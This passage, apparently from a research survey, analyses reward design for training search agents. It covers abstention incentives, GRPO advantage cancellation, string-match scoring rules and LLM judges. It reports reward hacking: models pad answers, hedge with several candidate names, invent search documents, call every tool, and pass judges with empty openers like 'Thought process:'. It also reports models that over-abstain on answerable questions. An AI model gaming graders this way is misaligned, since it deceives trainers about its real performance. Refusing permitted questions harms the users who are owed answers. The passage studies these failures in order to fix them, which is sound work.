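The released Search-R1 model almost never abstains under its own prompt. When the prompt allowed it to abstain, it did so on 36.6 percent of questions with the evidence deleted and 30.2 percent of questions with the evidence intact. It may have kept more of this behaviour because its training prompt never mentioned abstaining, so there were few abstentions for the reward to discourage.

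### Why guessing pays

Exact match scores an abstention 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of matching. The usual training questions all have answers, so abstaining on them never earns a reward.

Suppose that in a GRPO group of five rollouts, one answers correctly, two answer incorrectly and two abstain. The correct one gets an advantage of +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. Training discourages abstaining as much as answering incorrectly, but only a correct answer gets a positive advantage, so the model learns to answer rather than abstain.

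Replacing these guesses with abstentions would lower the expected score, so they earn reward by the earlier test for reward hacking. They count as hacks if the designers wanted answers only when the evidence supports them.

A designer can change the incentive by making a wrong answer cost $\lambda$, while an abstention still scores 0. Answering then earns

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

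This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose that after one search on the Citibank question, the model gives Madison a 40 percent chance of being right:

| Cost of a wrong answer, $\lambda$ | Answer only if $p$ exceeds | Expected score from answering at $p = 0.4$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.10 | Answer |
| 1 | 1/2 | −0.20 | Abstain |

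Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question. The argument, which they developed further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), applies even more directly to answer-only training, where the score determines how the model is updated.

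They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and penalizing a mistake by $t/(1-t)$. This rearranges the rule above, so a threshold of 90 percent means a penalty of 9. (For 75 percent they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold lets one model adapt to different stakes, whereas a hidden penalty trains it to a single level of caution.

### The hallucination tax

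Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that models without search also abstained less after reinforcement learning. They trained four models on mathematics problems and tested them on unanswerable questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30 to 8 percent. One test problem gives the average of a run of consecutive integers after one is erased, but leaves out that the run begins with 1. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

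*AbstentionBench* (2025) reports the same direction of change for another family of models, Tülu, in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers made abstention worse.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the search agent ReSearch with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. On 80 multi-hop questions, "I don't know" responses fell from 18.75 to 3.65 percent and accuracy rose from 41.25 to 51.25 percent, so wrong answers rose from 40 to about 45 percent. In net terms, about two thirds of the lost abstentions became right answers and one third became wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

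As a simple remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a score of 1 for refusing those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent on school mathematics and from 57 to 50 percent on a set of competition problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, another model's average accuracy fell from about 55 to 45 percent.

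They also report that the model refused 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9 percent, and conclude that it had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. That conclusion needs another test, because all their answerable test questions were mathematical, and a model that refused every factual question would have done just as well.

The remedy is less dependable for search agents. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made 30 percent of the training questions unanswerable. A model trained from scratch then refused 52.2 percent of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2 to 30.5 percent. A model that had first imitated good search rollouts refused only 1.8 percent, probably because it almost never tried refusing during training, so the reward had few refusals to reinforce.

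### How GRPO cancels the penalty

A penalty for wrong answers gives the right incentive on paper, but GRPO distorts it. *EchoSpec* includes the derivation. Suppose that none of the $G$ rollouts in a group is correct. If $k$ abstain and score 0, and the other $G-k$ are wrong and score $-\lambda$, the mean and standard deviation are

$$-\lambda\,\frac{G-k}{G} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\,\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

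The mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards are both proportional to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If $k$ of the $G$ responses abstain and the rest are wrong, each abstention gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong answer gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. With one abstention and four wrong answers, these are +2 and −0.5, whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 0.01. The small search penalty discussed earlier had the same problem.

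A weak model fails on many questions, and the group of answers sampled for each one pushes it strongly towards abstaining. Yang and colleagues tried $\lambda = 0.1$ with standard GRPO. At that setting, the model should have answered whenever its chance of being right exceeded about 9 percent. Within 50 training steps, it was abstaining on 61 to 79 percent of the answerable questions.

They fix this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the lone abstention in the failed group then gets +0.08. In a group with one right answer and four wrong ones, the right answer gets +0.88. Finding the right answer now counts for eleven times as much as avoiding a mistake, so the size of the penalty matters again.

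The distortion takes another form once a model mostly abstains. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, consider groups with a single answer among abstentions. In a group of five, that answer gets +2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, for any $\lambda$. Answering therefore earns a positive reward on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half, even if the designer set $\lambda$ to 9 to demand 90 percent confidence. *TruthRL* (2025) trains with GRPO at $\lambda = 1$, where the intended threshold is already one half. Che and colleagues cite this as one reason TruthRL reduced false answers without making the model refuse nearly everything.

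### Abstaining too often

A designer can reward abstentions instead of penalising wrong answers. If an abstention earns $r$ and a wrong answer earns 0, answering has the higher expected reward when $p > r$. When Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent from scratch with $r = 0.05$, it ended up refusing 99.9 percent of questions and answering none correctly. The cancellation could explain why such a small reward had such a large effect, because in a group with no correct answers an abstention worth 0.05 gets the same advantage as one worth 0.9.

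They call this catastrophic reward hacking. But a model that always refuses gets a reward of about 0.05 per question, while the model they trained with no reward for refusing answered 49.3 percent correctly. Refusing scored higher than the failed attempts in its group but missed most of the available reward, so this is better described as failed training than as a successful hack. *KARL* (2026) describes the same "abstention trap" in models without search. Early in training, most groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and the model learns to abstain before it learns which questions it can answer.

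Removing the division by the standard deviation doesn't always prevent this. Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the division, on a mix of easy and hard questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time.

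The losses on hard questions had taught the model to abstain in general. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the model kept answering the easy ones. The penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help, because its effect on the choice between answering and abstaining, like the reward's, fades as the probability of answering approaches zero. A 7B model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

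Several methods try to reward abstention only where it is appropriate:

- *BAPO* gives 0.5 for "I don't know" only if no rollout in the group is correct. This condition wasn't enough by itself, since the model still learned to give up on hard questions. The full method mostly withholds the reward until accuracy stops improving, and then applies it only where the model's answers to a question have largely converged.
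- Zhang and colleagues first estimate the model's success rate $p$ on each question. The reward for abstaining starts from $1-p^{0.2}$, which is about 0.13 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.45 when it succeeds one time in twenty. It falls if the model abstains more than expected.
- *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an expression of uncertainty the same score as a correct answer. Always abstaining would earn full marks under this rule, but the trained model abstained on 55.2 percent of PopQA questions. It may have kept answering the others because a group of correct answers gives it no reason to change.

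When the model was first trained by imitation, the method of Zhang and colleagues raised precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, from 55.9 to 66.2 percent, but accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2 to 52.9 percent. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave similar precision but cut accuracy to 48.8 percent, so adjusting the reward to the question helped. But the benefit may not transfer to other conditions. When Yang and colleagues ran the released model in their own setup, it never explicitly abstained on the questions whose evidence had been deleted. In about 60 percent of the rollouts on one of their two test sets, it was still asking for another search after using the four allowed.

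A model can also raise its precision by declining more questions of every kind, answerable or not. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align, a 7B model fine-tuned to abstain. Its rate of correct abstentions rose from 57.0 to 89.7 percent, but it attempted only 42.7 percent of the answerable questions. The original model, before fine-tuning, correctly answered 52.4 percent of the answerable questions that Trust-Align declined.

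Che and colleagues propose removing the choice from training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence $c$, and its score is

$$2Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term is smallest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right, so honest confidence earns the most. The developer sets a threshold afterwards and withholds answers below it. In a single run with a 7B model, the system answered 98 percent of questions and was right on 94 percent of those. The questions didn't involve search, and the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so it's unclear whether a search agent could report it in words.

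### Teaching a model to look past the copies

Training in *EchoSpec* begins with imitation, because penalising wrong answers doesn't teach a model to find better evidence. A 32B model attempts questions in the edited collections with a hint naming the articles that lead to the answer. The researchers keep 3,582 rollouts that reach the right outcome by a traceable route, remove the hint and train the smaller model on them.

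The next stage is reinforcement learning, again on edited collections. A correct answer earns 1 if the model retrieved the primary passage and 0.25 if it didn't. Abstaining earns 1 when the evidence is gone and 0 otherwise, and any other response earns −0.1. The model also gets a bonus for retrieving the right articles, whatever its final answer, which rewards searching without favouring answering or abstaining. The search engine also skips passages it has already returned, which stops the same copies from filling every list of results.

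| 7B model | Deference, eight copies (%) | Retrieved the primary passage, eight copies (%) | Abstains, evidence deleted (%) | Exact match, seven test sets (%) | Precision, seven test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 58.8 | 7.1 | 49.2 | 28.8 | 41.1 |
| Exact-match training | 67.7 | 15.9 | 1.4 | 36.5 | 37.2 |
| EchoSpec without imitation | 69.4 | 9.4 | 32.5 | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| EchoSpec | 28.9 | 25.8 | 37.6 | 34.9 | 47.1 |

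The new reward by itself preserved much of the abstention but did not reduce copying. Imitation alone lowered deference to 47.2 percent, and the two stages together lowered it to 28.9 percent. When the 7B model produced its own guided examples instead of using the stronger teacher's, deference after both stages was 51.5 percent.

The full method also works better when the false passages are familiar. Deference was 19.0 percent on copies written by the same language model that wrote the training copies, and 38.8 percent on copies written by a different one. With eight false copies present, the trained model still answered only 16.7 percent of questions correctly, up from 5.5 percent for the base model.

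A filter called TrustRAG, which discards clusters of suspiciously similar passages, lowered the untrained model's deference to 22.8 percent, below EchoSpec's. But accuracy with eight copies reached only 9.4 percent, because removing false passages doesn't retrieve the true one. With a single false copy, the filter has no cluster to detect, and deference was 35.4 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for EchoSpec. Using TrustRAG and EchoSpec together lowered deference with eight copies to 12.8 percent and raised accuracy to 19.0 percent.

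The trained 7B model is still poor at recognising when evidence is missing. It abstained on 37.6 percent of questions when the evidence was deleted and 27.8 percent when it was intact, a gap barely wider than that of the untrained models. The Llama model learned the distinction better, abstaining on 52.5 and 25.0 percent, but that result comes from a single training run.

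## How can rules that compare answer strings be gamed?

Suppose a model has searched on the Citibank question and still can't decide between James Madison and Thomas Jefferson. It can give its better guess, which has a chance $p$ of being right, or it can answer "James Madison or Thomas Jefferson". If one of the two is certainly right, the expected scores are:

| Final answer | Exact match | Cover match | Token F1 |
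|---|---|---|---|
| The better guess alone | $p$ | $p$ | $p$ |
| Both names | 0 | 1 | 4/7 |

The double answer has five words and shares two of them with a two-word reference answer. Its token F1 is therefore 2 × 2/(5 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.57, whichever president is right.

Under exact match, the model does best by naming only its better guess, however weak, for the same reason that guessing beats abstaining. Cover match always favours naming both. Token F1 favours naming both when $p$, the chance that the better guess is right, is below 4/7. This range is narrow because $p$ is at least 1/2. Dropping "or" raises the upper limit to 2/3, which is the score for the remaining four words.

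Hedging pays more when there are more candidates. Suppose every candidate has a two-word name, no two names share a word, and the model lists the $k$ likeliest with nothing in between. If their chances of being right are $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_k$, the expected token F1 is

$$\frac{2}{k+1}\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k)$$

Under token F1, listing two names scores higher on average than giving one whenever $p_2$, the chance that the second name is correct, is more than half of $p_1$, the chance that the first is. With three equally likely presidents, one name scores 1/3 on average and all three score 1/2. Adding more names eventually lowers the expected score, but an uncertain model still gains by hedging. Under cover match, the expected score is the sum of the chances of the listed names, so adding another name never lowers it.

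### Text that contains the answer by accident

A model can also game cover match without listing guesses. Asked whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older, it can get full marks by copying both names from the question. If the reference answer is "no", a plain substring rule accepts "I do not know", because "no" occurs inside "not" and "know".

Cover match, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, can pass wrong answers even when the model was not trained against it. Song and colleagues tested IRCoT, a prompting method that alternates retrieval with step-by-step reasoning, with GPT-4o-mini. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 49.2 percent of its answers contained the reference, but a language model acting as judge accepted only 11.4 percent. The judge may have rejected some answers that were right but rambling. Still, many questions in that set compare two named people or works, and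 an answer that discusses both will contain the reference whatever it concludes. Song and colleagues' own trained model had learned to answer briefly, and its scores were close, at 63.6 percent by cover match and 65.0 percent by the judge.

Tests still commonly check whether the target answer appears anywhere in the model's output. Inspect, the evaluation tool of the UK's AI Security Institute, has a built-in scorer that does this.

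A model can learn to exploit the same weakness when it is in the reward. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a 7B model to use chemistry software. The reward compared the model's tool calls with a reference list, so it wasn't an outcome reward, but one version measured only recall, which, like cover match, doesn't penalize extra items. Within 100 training steps, and with no imitation stage beforehand, the model learned to call every tool. Its F1 score for choosing tools was 32.8 percent. Adding a precision term to the reward raised this to 95.4 percent, and the number of calls came within 0.1 of the reference on average.

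### What happened in search training

Song and colleagues tightened R1-Searcher's format rules as problems appeared. They list four problems, which they describe together as reward hacking and unreasonable solutions, but do not say which problems belong to which category or how often each occurred.

The clearest hack appeared in training on cover match, where the model often wrote long responses that contained the right answer among irrelevant information. By the earlier test this is reward hacking, because the extra text raised the chance of a match. The format rules probably limited the padding, since they allow only a short final answer between the answer tags. A model that padded every answer would almost never match the reference exactly, but in the published comparison the model trained on cover match did so on 50.5 percent of questions, averaged over three test sets. Its answers contained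 the reference on 59.5 percent. That gap of 9.0 points is only slightly wider than the 7.6 points for a model trained on token F1.

R1-Searcher's model also invented search results, writing its own text between document tags without having sent a query. Song and colleagues don't report whether this raised the score, but the answer reward alone did nothing to discourage it. Writing out remembered facts as a passage may even have helped the model answer. If so, designers who wanted retrieved evidence would consider the invented documents a hack.

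To stop the model from inventing documents, the format rules forbid documents without a query, and a rollout that breaks any rule loses 2 points. A perfect answer in a rollout with invented documents therefore scores −1, below the 0 for a correctly formatted wrong answer.

The other two problems look like training failures. Runs that started from a base model, with no penalty for drifting away from it, occasionally produced gibberish late in training, which loses reward because it breaks the format. The Llama model also tended to answer without searching, as described earlier, but nothing in the results suggests that this earned it more reward than searching well would have.

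#### An exploit under the wrong name

*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to search using results written by a second language model, which saves the cost of a real search engine. In preliminary experiments, an exact-match reward often led the model to write excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the right one.

This behaviour fits cover match, not strict equality, under which a single extra word turns a match into a miss. Sun and colleagues define exact match strictly when they evaluate their models, but they give no formula for the reward in the early experiments, and it was probably a containment test that they called exact match. Another study also counts against their account, because exact match produced shorter answers there. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two runs over their first 250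 steps, and answers were about 18 percent longer on average under token F1 than under exact match. The longer answers could reflect hedging or just fuller wording.

Sun and colleagues switched to token F1 because it balances precision and recall. So did Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LeTS*, a method that adds step-level scores to the answer reward. They write that exact match is known to induce reward hacking and cite R1-Searcher, but Song and colleagues reported the problem there for cover match. Both groups that switched to F1 thus seem to have rejected exact match because of an exploit it doesn't allow. There may be other reasons to avoid exact match, and three studies have tested this by training otherwise identical models on different rules.

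### Which rule trains the better model?

The results of the three comparisons conflict on whether exact match or token F1 works better. The first row below gives average cover match over three test sets, and the other rows give average exact match over seven.

| Study | Model | Exact-match reward (%) | Token F1 reward (%) | Third reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 (cover match) |
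| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 42.2 | 39.1 | 42.9 (F1 with penalties) |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7 | 28.8 | 32.1 (F1 with penalties) |
| Jayadas and colleagues | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 27.1 | 30.5 | 30.7 (F1 with a format floor) |

#### R1-Searcher: a loss on two test sets

Song and colleagues suggest that exact match did badly because it is too strict for open-ended questions. But the gap between the model trained on exact match and the one trained on token F1 varied widely by benchmark. The two models scored 62.0 and 65.4 percent on HotpotQA, 29.0 and 63.6 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 28.0 and 52.8 percent on Bamboogle.

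On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model's answers scored 29.0 percent on exact match, 29.0 on cover match and 30.0 on token F1, so nearly all the answers that failed exact match shared no words with the reference. The model was naming the wrong thing, so wording can't explain the result. Its responses also became shorter during training, which may mean that it cut short its searching or reasoning. Strict matching could have caused that indirectly, by making rewards too rare to learn from.

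The comparison changed the reward scale as well as the matching rule. Exact match and cover match gave a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, while token F1 gave between 0 and 1. After the 2-point penalty for bad formatting, a right answer in a bad format scored the same as a wrong answer in a good format under the first two rules, but 1 point less under token F1. The difference in scale can't fully explain the results, because cover match used the same scale as exact match and did almost as well as token F1.

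#### Search-R1++: a model that stops answering

Xu and colleagues rebuilt the Search-R1 set-up and trained with PPO for 600 steps. Their prompt leaves out written reasoning, so the model goes straight to its queries and answer. Under token F1, training was unstable. The score fell sharply at certain points, each time because the model answered in fewer rollouts. When it did answer, its accuracy stayed fairly steady.

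They call this answer avoidance and explain that a missing answer scores 0, just as a wrong one does, so the model settles into the simpler behaviour of writing no answer. This isn't reward hacking, because the model's score goes down.

Their explanation doesn't account for the difference between the two rules, because exact match also gives 0 to both missing and wrong answers. If anything, exact match gives a model less reason to answer, since token F1 often gives partial credit for a wrong answer.

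Answer avoidance also occurred in one of their own exact-match runs, which used Search-R1's original prompt, the one that asks for reasoning. After that run collapsed, the model was asked when the first Curious George book came out. It retrieved a passage that gave 1941, repeatedly wrote "1941" in its reasoning, and never answered. The reference answer was 1939, so answering 1941 would have scored 0 anyway.

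The remedy was to subtract 0.1 from the reward if the model never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer:

$$R = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A missing answer now scores below a wrong one. The avoidance disappeared, and models of both sizes overtook their exact-match versions. But Xu and colleagues didn't try the same penalties with exact match, so the result doesn't show that token F1 is better when both rules include them. A model can also avoid the search penalty by making one pointless query. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing actions could invite reward hacking, but report that the effect was positive in practice.

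#### The 0.8B model: rollouts that never finish

Jayadas and colleagues trained with each reward using three random seeds, which set the order of the training questions and the random choices in the rollouts. The table gives average exact match at each run's best checkpoint within the first 180 steps, and the share of rollouts on the four multi-hop sets that ended without an answer.

| Reward | Seed 42 (%) | Seed 43 (%) | Seed 44 (%) | Mean (%) | Unfinished (%) |
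|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 22.8 |
| Token F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 12.7 |
| Token F1 with a 0.1 floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 5.0 |

Exact match came last with every seed. If the reward made no difference, a rule named in advance would come last every time by chance in one case in 27, and some rule would in one case in nine. The size of the gap depends heavily on seed 44. With further training, the exact-match run with that seed recovered to 31.8 percent, slightly above the run with the floor, so exact match may just be slower to learn from. Jayadas and colleagues also chose the best checkpoints using the same test questions they report, which inflates all the scores, perhaps unequally.

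The main problem with the model trained on exact match was that more than a fifth of its rollouts never produced an answer. When it did answer, it was no less accurate than the others. Among multi-hop rollouts that finished after two searches, it was right 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.8 percent for token F1 and 34.1 percent with the floor. This comparison is rough because the mix of questions in the finished rollouts differs between models.

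The token cap may be part of the cause, since a rollout that reaches it scores 0 under every rule. Under exact match, a wrong answer also scores 0, so finishing raises the score only when the answer is right. Under token F1, a wrong answer often scores a little, and with the floor, a well-formed one always scores above 0. The incentive to finish grows across these three rules, and the share of unfinished rollouts falls in the same order. Like the earlier explanation about groups in which every rollout fails, this remains a hypothesis, since Jayadas and colleagues didn't vary the cap.

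#### How far the results can be reconciled

By the same reasoning, answer avoidance should be worse under exact match than under token F1, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite with their own prompt.

Differences in the rewards explain some of the conflict. R1-Searcher combined token F1 with a penalty of 2 for bad format, which includes leaving out the tagged answer. Its reward is therefore closer to Xu and colleagues' F1 with penalties than to their plain F1. In both 7B studies, training with token F1 led to higher scores than training with exact match when failing to answer was penalized.

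Results for plain token F1 still conflict. Training on it led to collapse in Xu and colleagues' 7B and 3B models but not in any of the three 0.8B runs. Sun and colleagues also trained on token F1 without a format reward and report that responses stayed well formed. Their default algorithm was REINFORCE, which, like GRPO in the 0.8B runs, has no critic. The critic in PPO, which Xu and colleagues used, might therefore be the cause. But Xu and colleagues' exact-match training with PPO and the same prompt was stable, and the studies also differ in training questions, prompts and length limits. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that the trigger for the collapse is still unknown.

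Chance may account for some of the smaller differences. In the 0.8B study, runs with the same reward differed by 3.0 to 5.2 points depending only on the seed. Song et al. and Xu et al. give a single figure for each reward. If larger models vary as much, the 3.1-point lead of exact match over plain F1 at 7B and the 0.7-point lead of F1 with penalties over exact match could both be due to chance. R1-Searcher's 20.9-point gap is too large for ordinary variation between successful runs, but one failed run could produce it.

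### Paying for format

A format reward gives a model some credit for using the tags correctly. The 0.1 floor that Jayadas and colleagues tested comes from ReSearch. Zhang and colleagues instead use a sum in *LeTS*, where a rollout in the correct format earns $0.9\,F_1 + 0.1$ and any other rollout earns 0.

Both rules give a well-formed wrong answer a reward of 0.1. Under the floor, but not the sum, a partly correct answer can receive less than that, because the floor replaces the F1 score only when that score is exactly 0. For example, a 25-word answer that shares one word with a two-word reference has an F1 of 2/27, or about 0.07.

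Credit for format makes the training reward a misleading measure of progress. These are the highest values that Jayadas and colleagues recorded during training with seed 44:

| Reward | Highest training reward | Highest exact-match rate in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6 |
| Token F1 | 0.314 | 21.9 |
| Token F1 with a 0.1 floor | 0.358 | 20.5 |

The run with the highest reward had the lowest rate of exact matches. At the first measurement, all three models matched the reference equally often, but their rewards were already 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. Anyone choosing a recipe from the reward curves alone would pick the floor for the wrong reason.

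The floor's effect on learning depends on how many rollouts are well formed. Suppose a GRPO group has five rollouts, where one gives a well-formed wrong answer and the other four hit the token cap. The scores are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2, the same as a lone correct answer would get. Training then reinforces everything in that rollout, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

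The 0.1 floor for well-formed answers teaches the model to finish. The effect fades as more answers become well formed, because when all five rollouts are well formed and share nothing with the reference, they all score 0.1 and the group provides no training signal. With seed 42, 98.2 percent of answers were valid with the floor, compared with 89.3 percent with plain token F1, but exact match was only 0.9 points higher. The floor rewards wrong answers for being well formed, even though that isn't the task. In these runs, however, the loophole was small and did not visibly reduce accuracy.

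Tags can multiply even when the reward ignores them. In Xu and colleagues' runs with the original prompt, the model wrote more and more pairs of reasoning tags before training collapsed, some of them empty. Shortly before the collapse, the number of tags in a rollout correlated with its reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Exact match scores only the final answer, so extra tags could not have raised the reward directly. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had found a shortcut to higher reward, but the tags may instead have been more common in rollouts that succeeded for other reasons, and PPO then reinforced them along with everything else.

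### Right answers in the wrong words

String rules also reject correct answers. One of the questions in Xu and colleagues' examples asks when Nigeria's capital moved from Lagos to Abuja, and the reference answer is "12 December 1991". Here is how the three rules would score some other replies:

| Final answer | Exact match | Cover match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12, 1991 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
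| It moved on 12 December 1991 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 12 December 1992 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Token F1 ignores word order, so it accepts the American form of the date, which the other two rules reject. But it gives a full date with the wrong year as much credit as the sentence containing the correct date, and more than the correct year alone. A model that isn't sure of the day can therefore raise its average score by guessing, if it has a fair chance of getting some of the words right.

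*An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes exact match as checkable but fragile when the same answer is expressed differently. The problem also affects mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested rule-based graders on several mathematical datasets and found that they rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average. The graders did well when an answer closely followed the form of the reference and failed on less usual forms. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, so a rule that works at the start of a project may reject more correct answers as the model improves.

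For search models, the gap between the exact-match score and a language model judge's score gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers exact match rejects. Zhang and colleagues scored a 7B ReSearch model both ways on four multi-hop question sets, and it averaged 39.0 percent by exact match and 51.4 percent by the judge. Some of that 12-point gap may come from the judge's mistakes. Cover match also misses correct answers. R1-Searcher's 7B model scored 65.4 percent on HotpotQA by cover match and 75.0 percent by a judge.

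A rule that rejects correct answers during training changes what the model learns. Suppose all five rollouts on the Citibank question find the right president, but two answer "James Madison" and three answer "President James Madison". Under exact match, the first two get an advantage of about +1.22 and the other three get about −0.82. Training then makes three good rollouts less likely because of one extra word. Over many questions, the effect on the rollouts' queries averages out, and the model mainly learns the wording used in the dataset's answers.

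Learning to give short answers raises the score without improving the model's searching or knowledge. This is hardly a hack, since the prompt asked for short answers, but it will look like progress when a trained model is compared with an untrained one on exact match.

Rewards that demand exact numbers can do more harm than good. The chemistry model in *One Policy Is Enough* had to report values that its tools returned. Only 57 percent of the numbers matched the reference digit for digit, but 92 percent were within 1 percent of it, so a numerical tolerance would have accepted most of the rejected values. A reward that also required verbatim values in the answer added more noise than signal, and training was less stable with it than with the other two rewards that included precision. A numerical tolerance doesn't work for names and phrases, so developers who want to accept different wordings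 often have a language model compare the answers, though it makes mistakes of its own.

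## What happens when the grader makes mistakes?

To avoid the wording problems of string rules, developers often use a second language model as a judge. It compares the trained model's answer with the reference answer, usually with the question also in view, and decides whether they agree. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on VerifyBench, a test of graders with human-checked labels, GPT-4o graded 94 percent of answers correctly and the rule-based program Math-Verify 67 percent. Math-Verify is at a disadvantage on this test because it was built for mathematics and some of the answers are plain text, but it would have the same disadvantage with a search agent, whose answers are also plain text.

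Judges sometimes reject right answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives). A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its true-positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts.

### Empty answers that judges accept

Zhao and colleagues found the problem when one of their own training runs collapsed. Partway through training, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. This is reward hacking, since the model earned full marks without giving an answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, reports that 94 percent of the outputs had become "Thought process:".

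Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten empty answers: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each judge was also given the reference answer, so it only had to check whether the two matched. The table gives the share of these answers that the judges accepted. The first column covers a set of factual and commonsense questions, and the second adds a general reasoning set and three sets of mathematics problems.

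| Judge | Factual questions, average (%) | All five sets, average (%) | Worst single case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

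The average result for General-Verifier, a model trained specifically for grading, hides a serious weakness. The model accepted under 10 percent of empty answers overall but 87 percent of the "Thought process:" answers to competition problems.

Among Qwen2.5 judges, the 32B and 72B models accepted more empty answers than those with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which had few false positives and agreed well with GPT-4o. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts cut the 72B judge's false-positive rate on the factual questions from 51.4 to 5.3 percent, but raised the 7B judge's rate on school mathematics from 12.8 to 87.6 percent.

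Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped much more on mathematics than on general reasoning. The 72B judge's rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on school math problems, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on the general reasoning set, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers agree. Perhaps a judge that sees the question starts to solve it and ends up grading its own solution, though the experiment doesn't test this.

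Zhao and colleagues also retrained the judge. They added 20,000 responses to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. Each added response was cut off after its first sentence, which usually announces a solution without giving any of it, and was labelled wrong. A 7B model trained on the combined set, Master-RM, accepted 0.1 percent of the empty answers and agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. But most of the improvement came from the older data. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model and was trained on only the original 160,000 examples, accepted 1.1 percent. Gupta and Joshi point out that the retrained judge has been tested only on fixed answers and not as the reward in a training run, where the model has thousands of attempts to find something else the judge will accept.

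### When the errors are random

A judge that makes mistakes isn't necessarily useless for training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error GRPO can tolerate if the errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. The result depends on the difference between the judge's true-positive rate $T$ and its false-positive rate $F$:

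$$J = T - F$$

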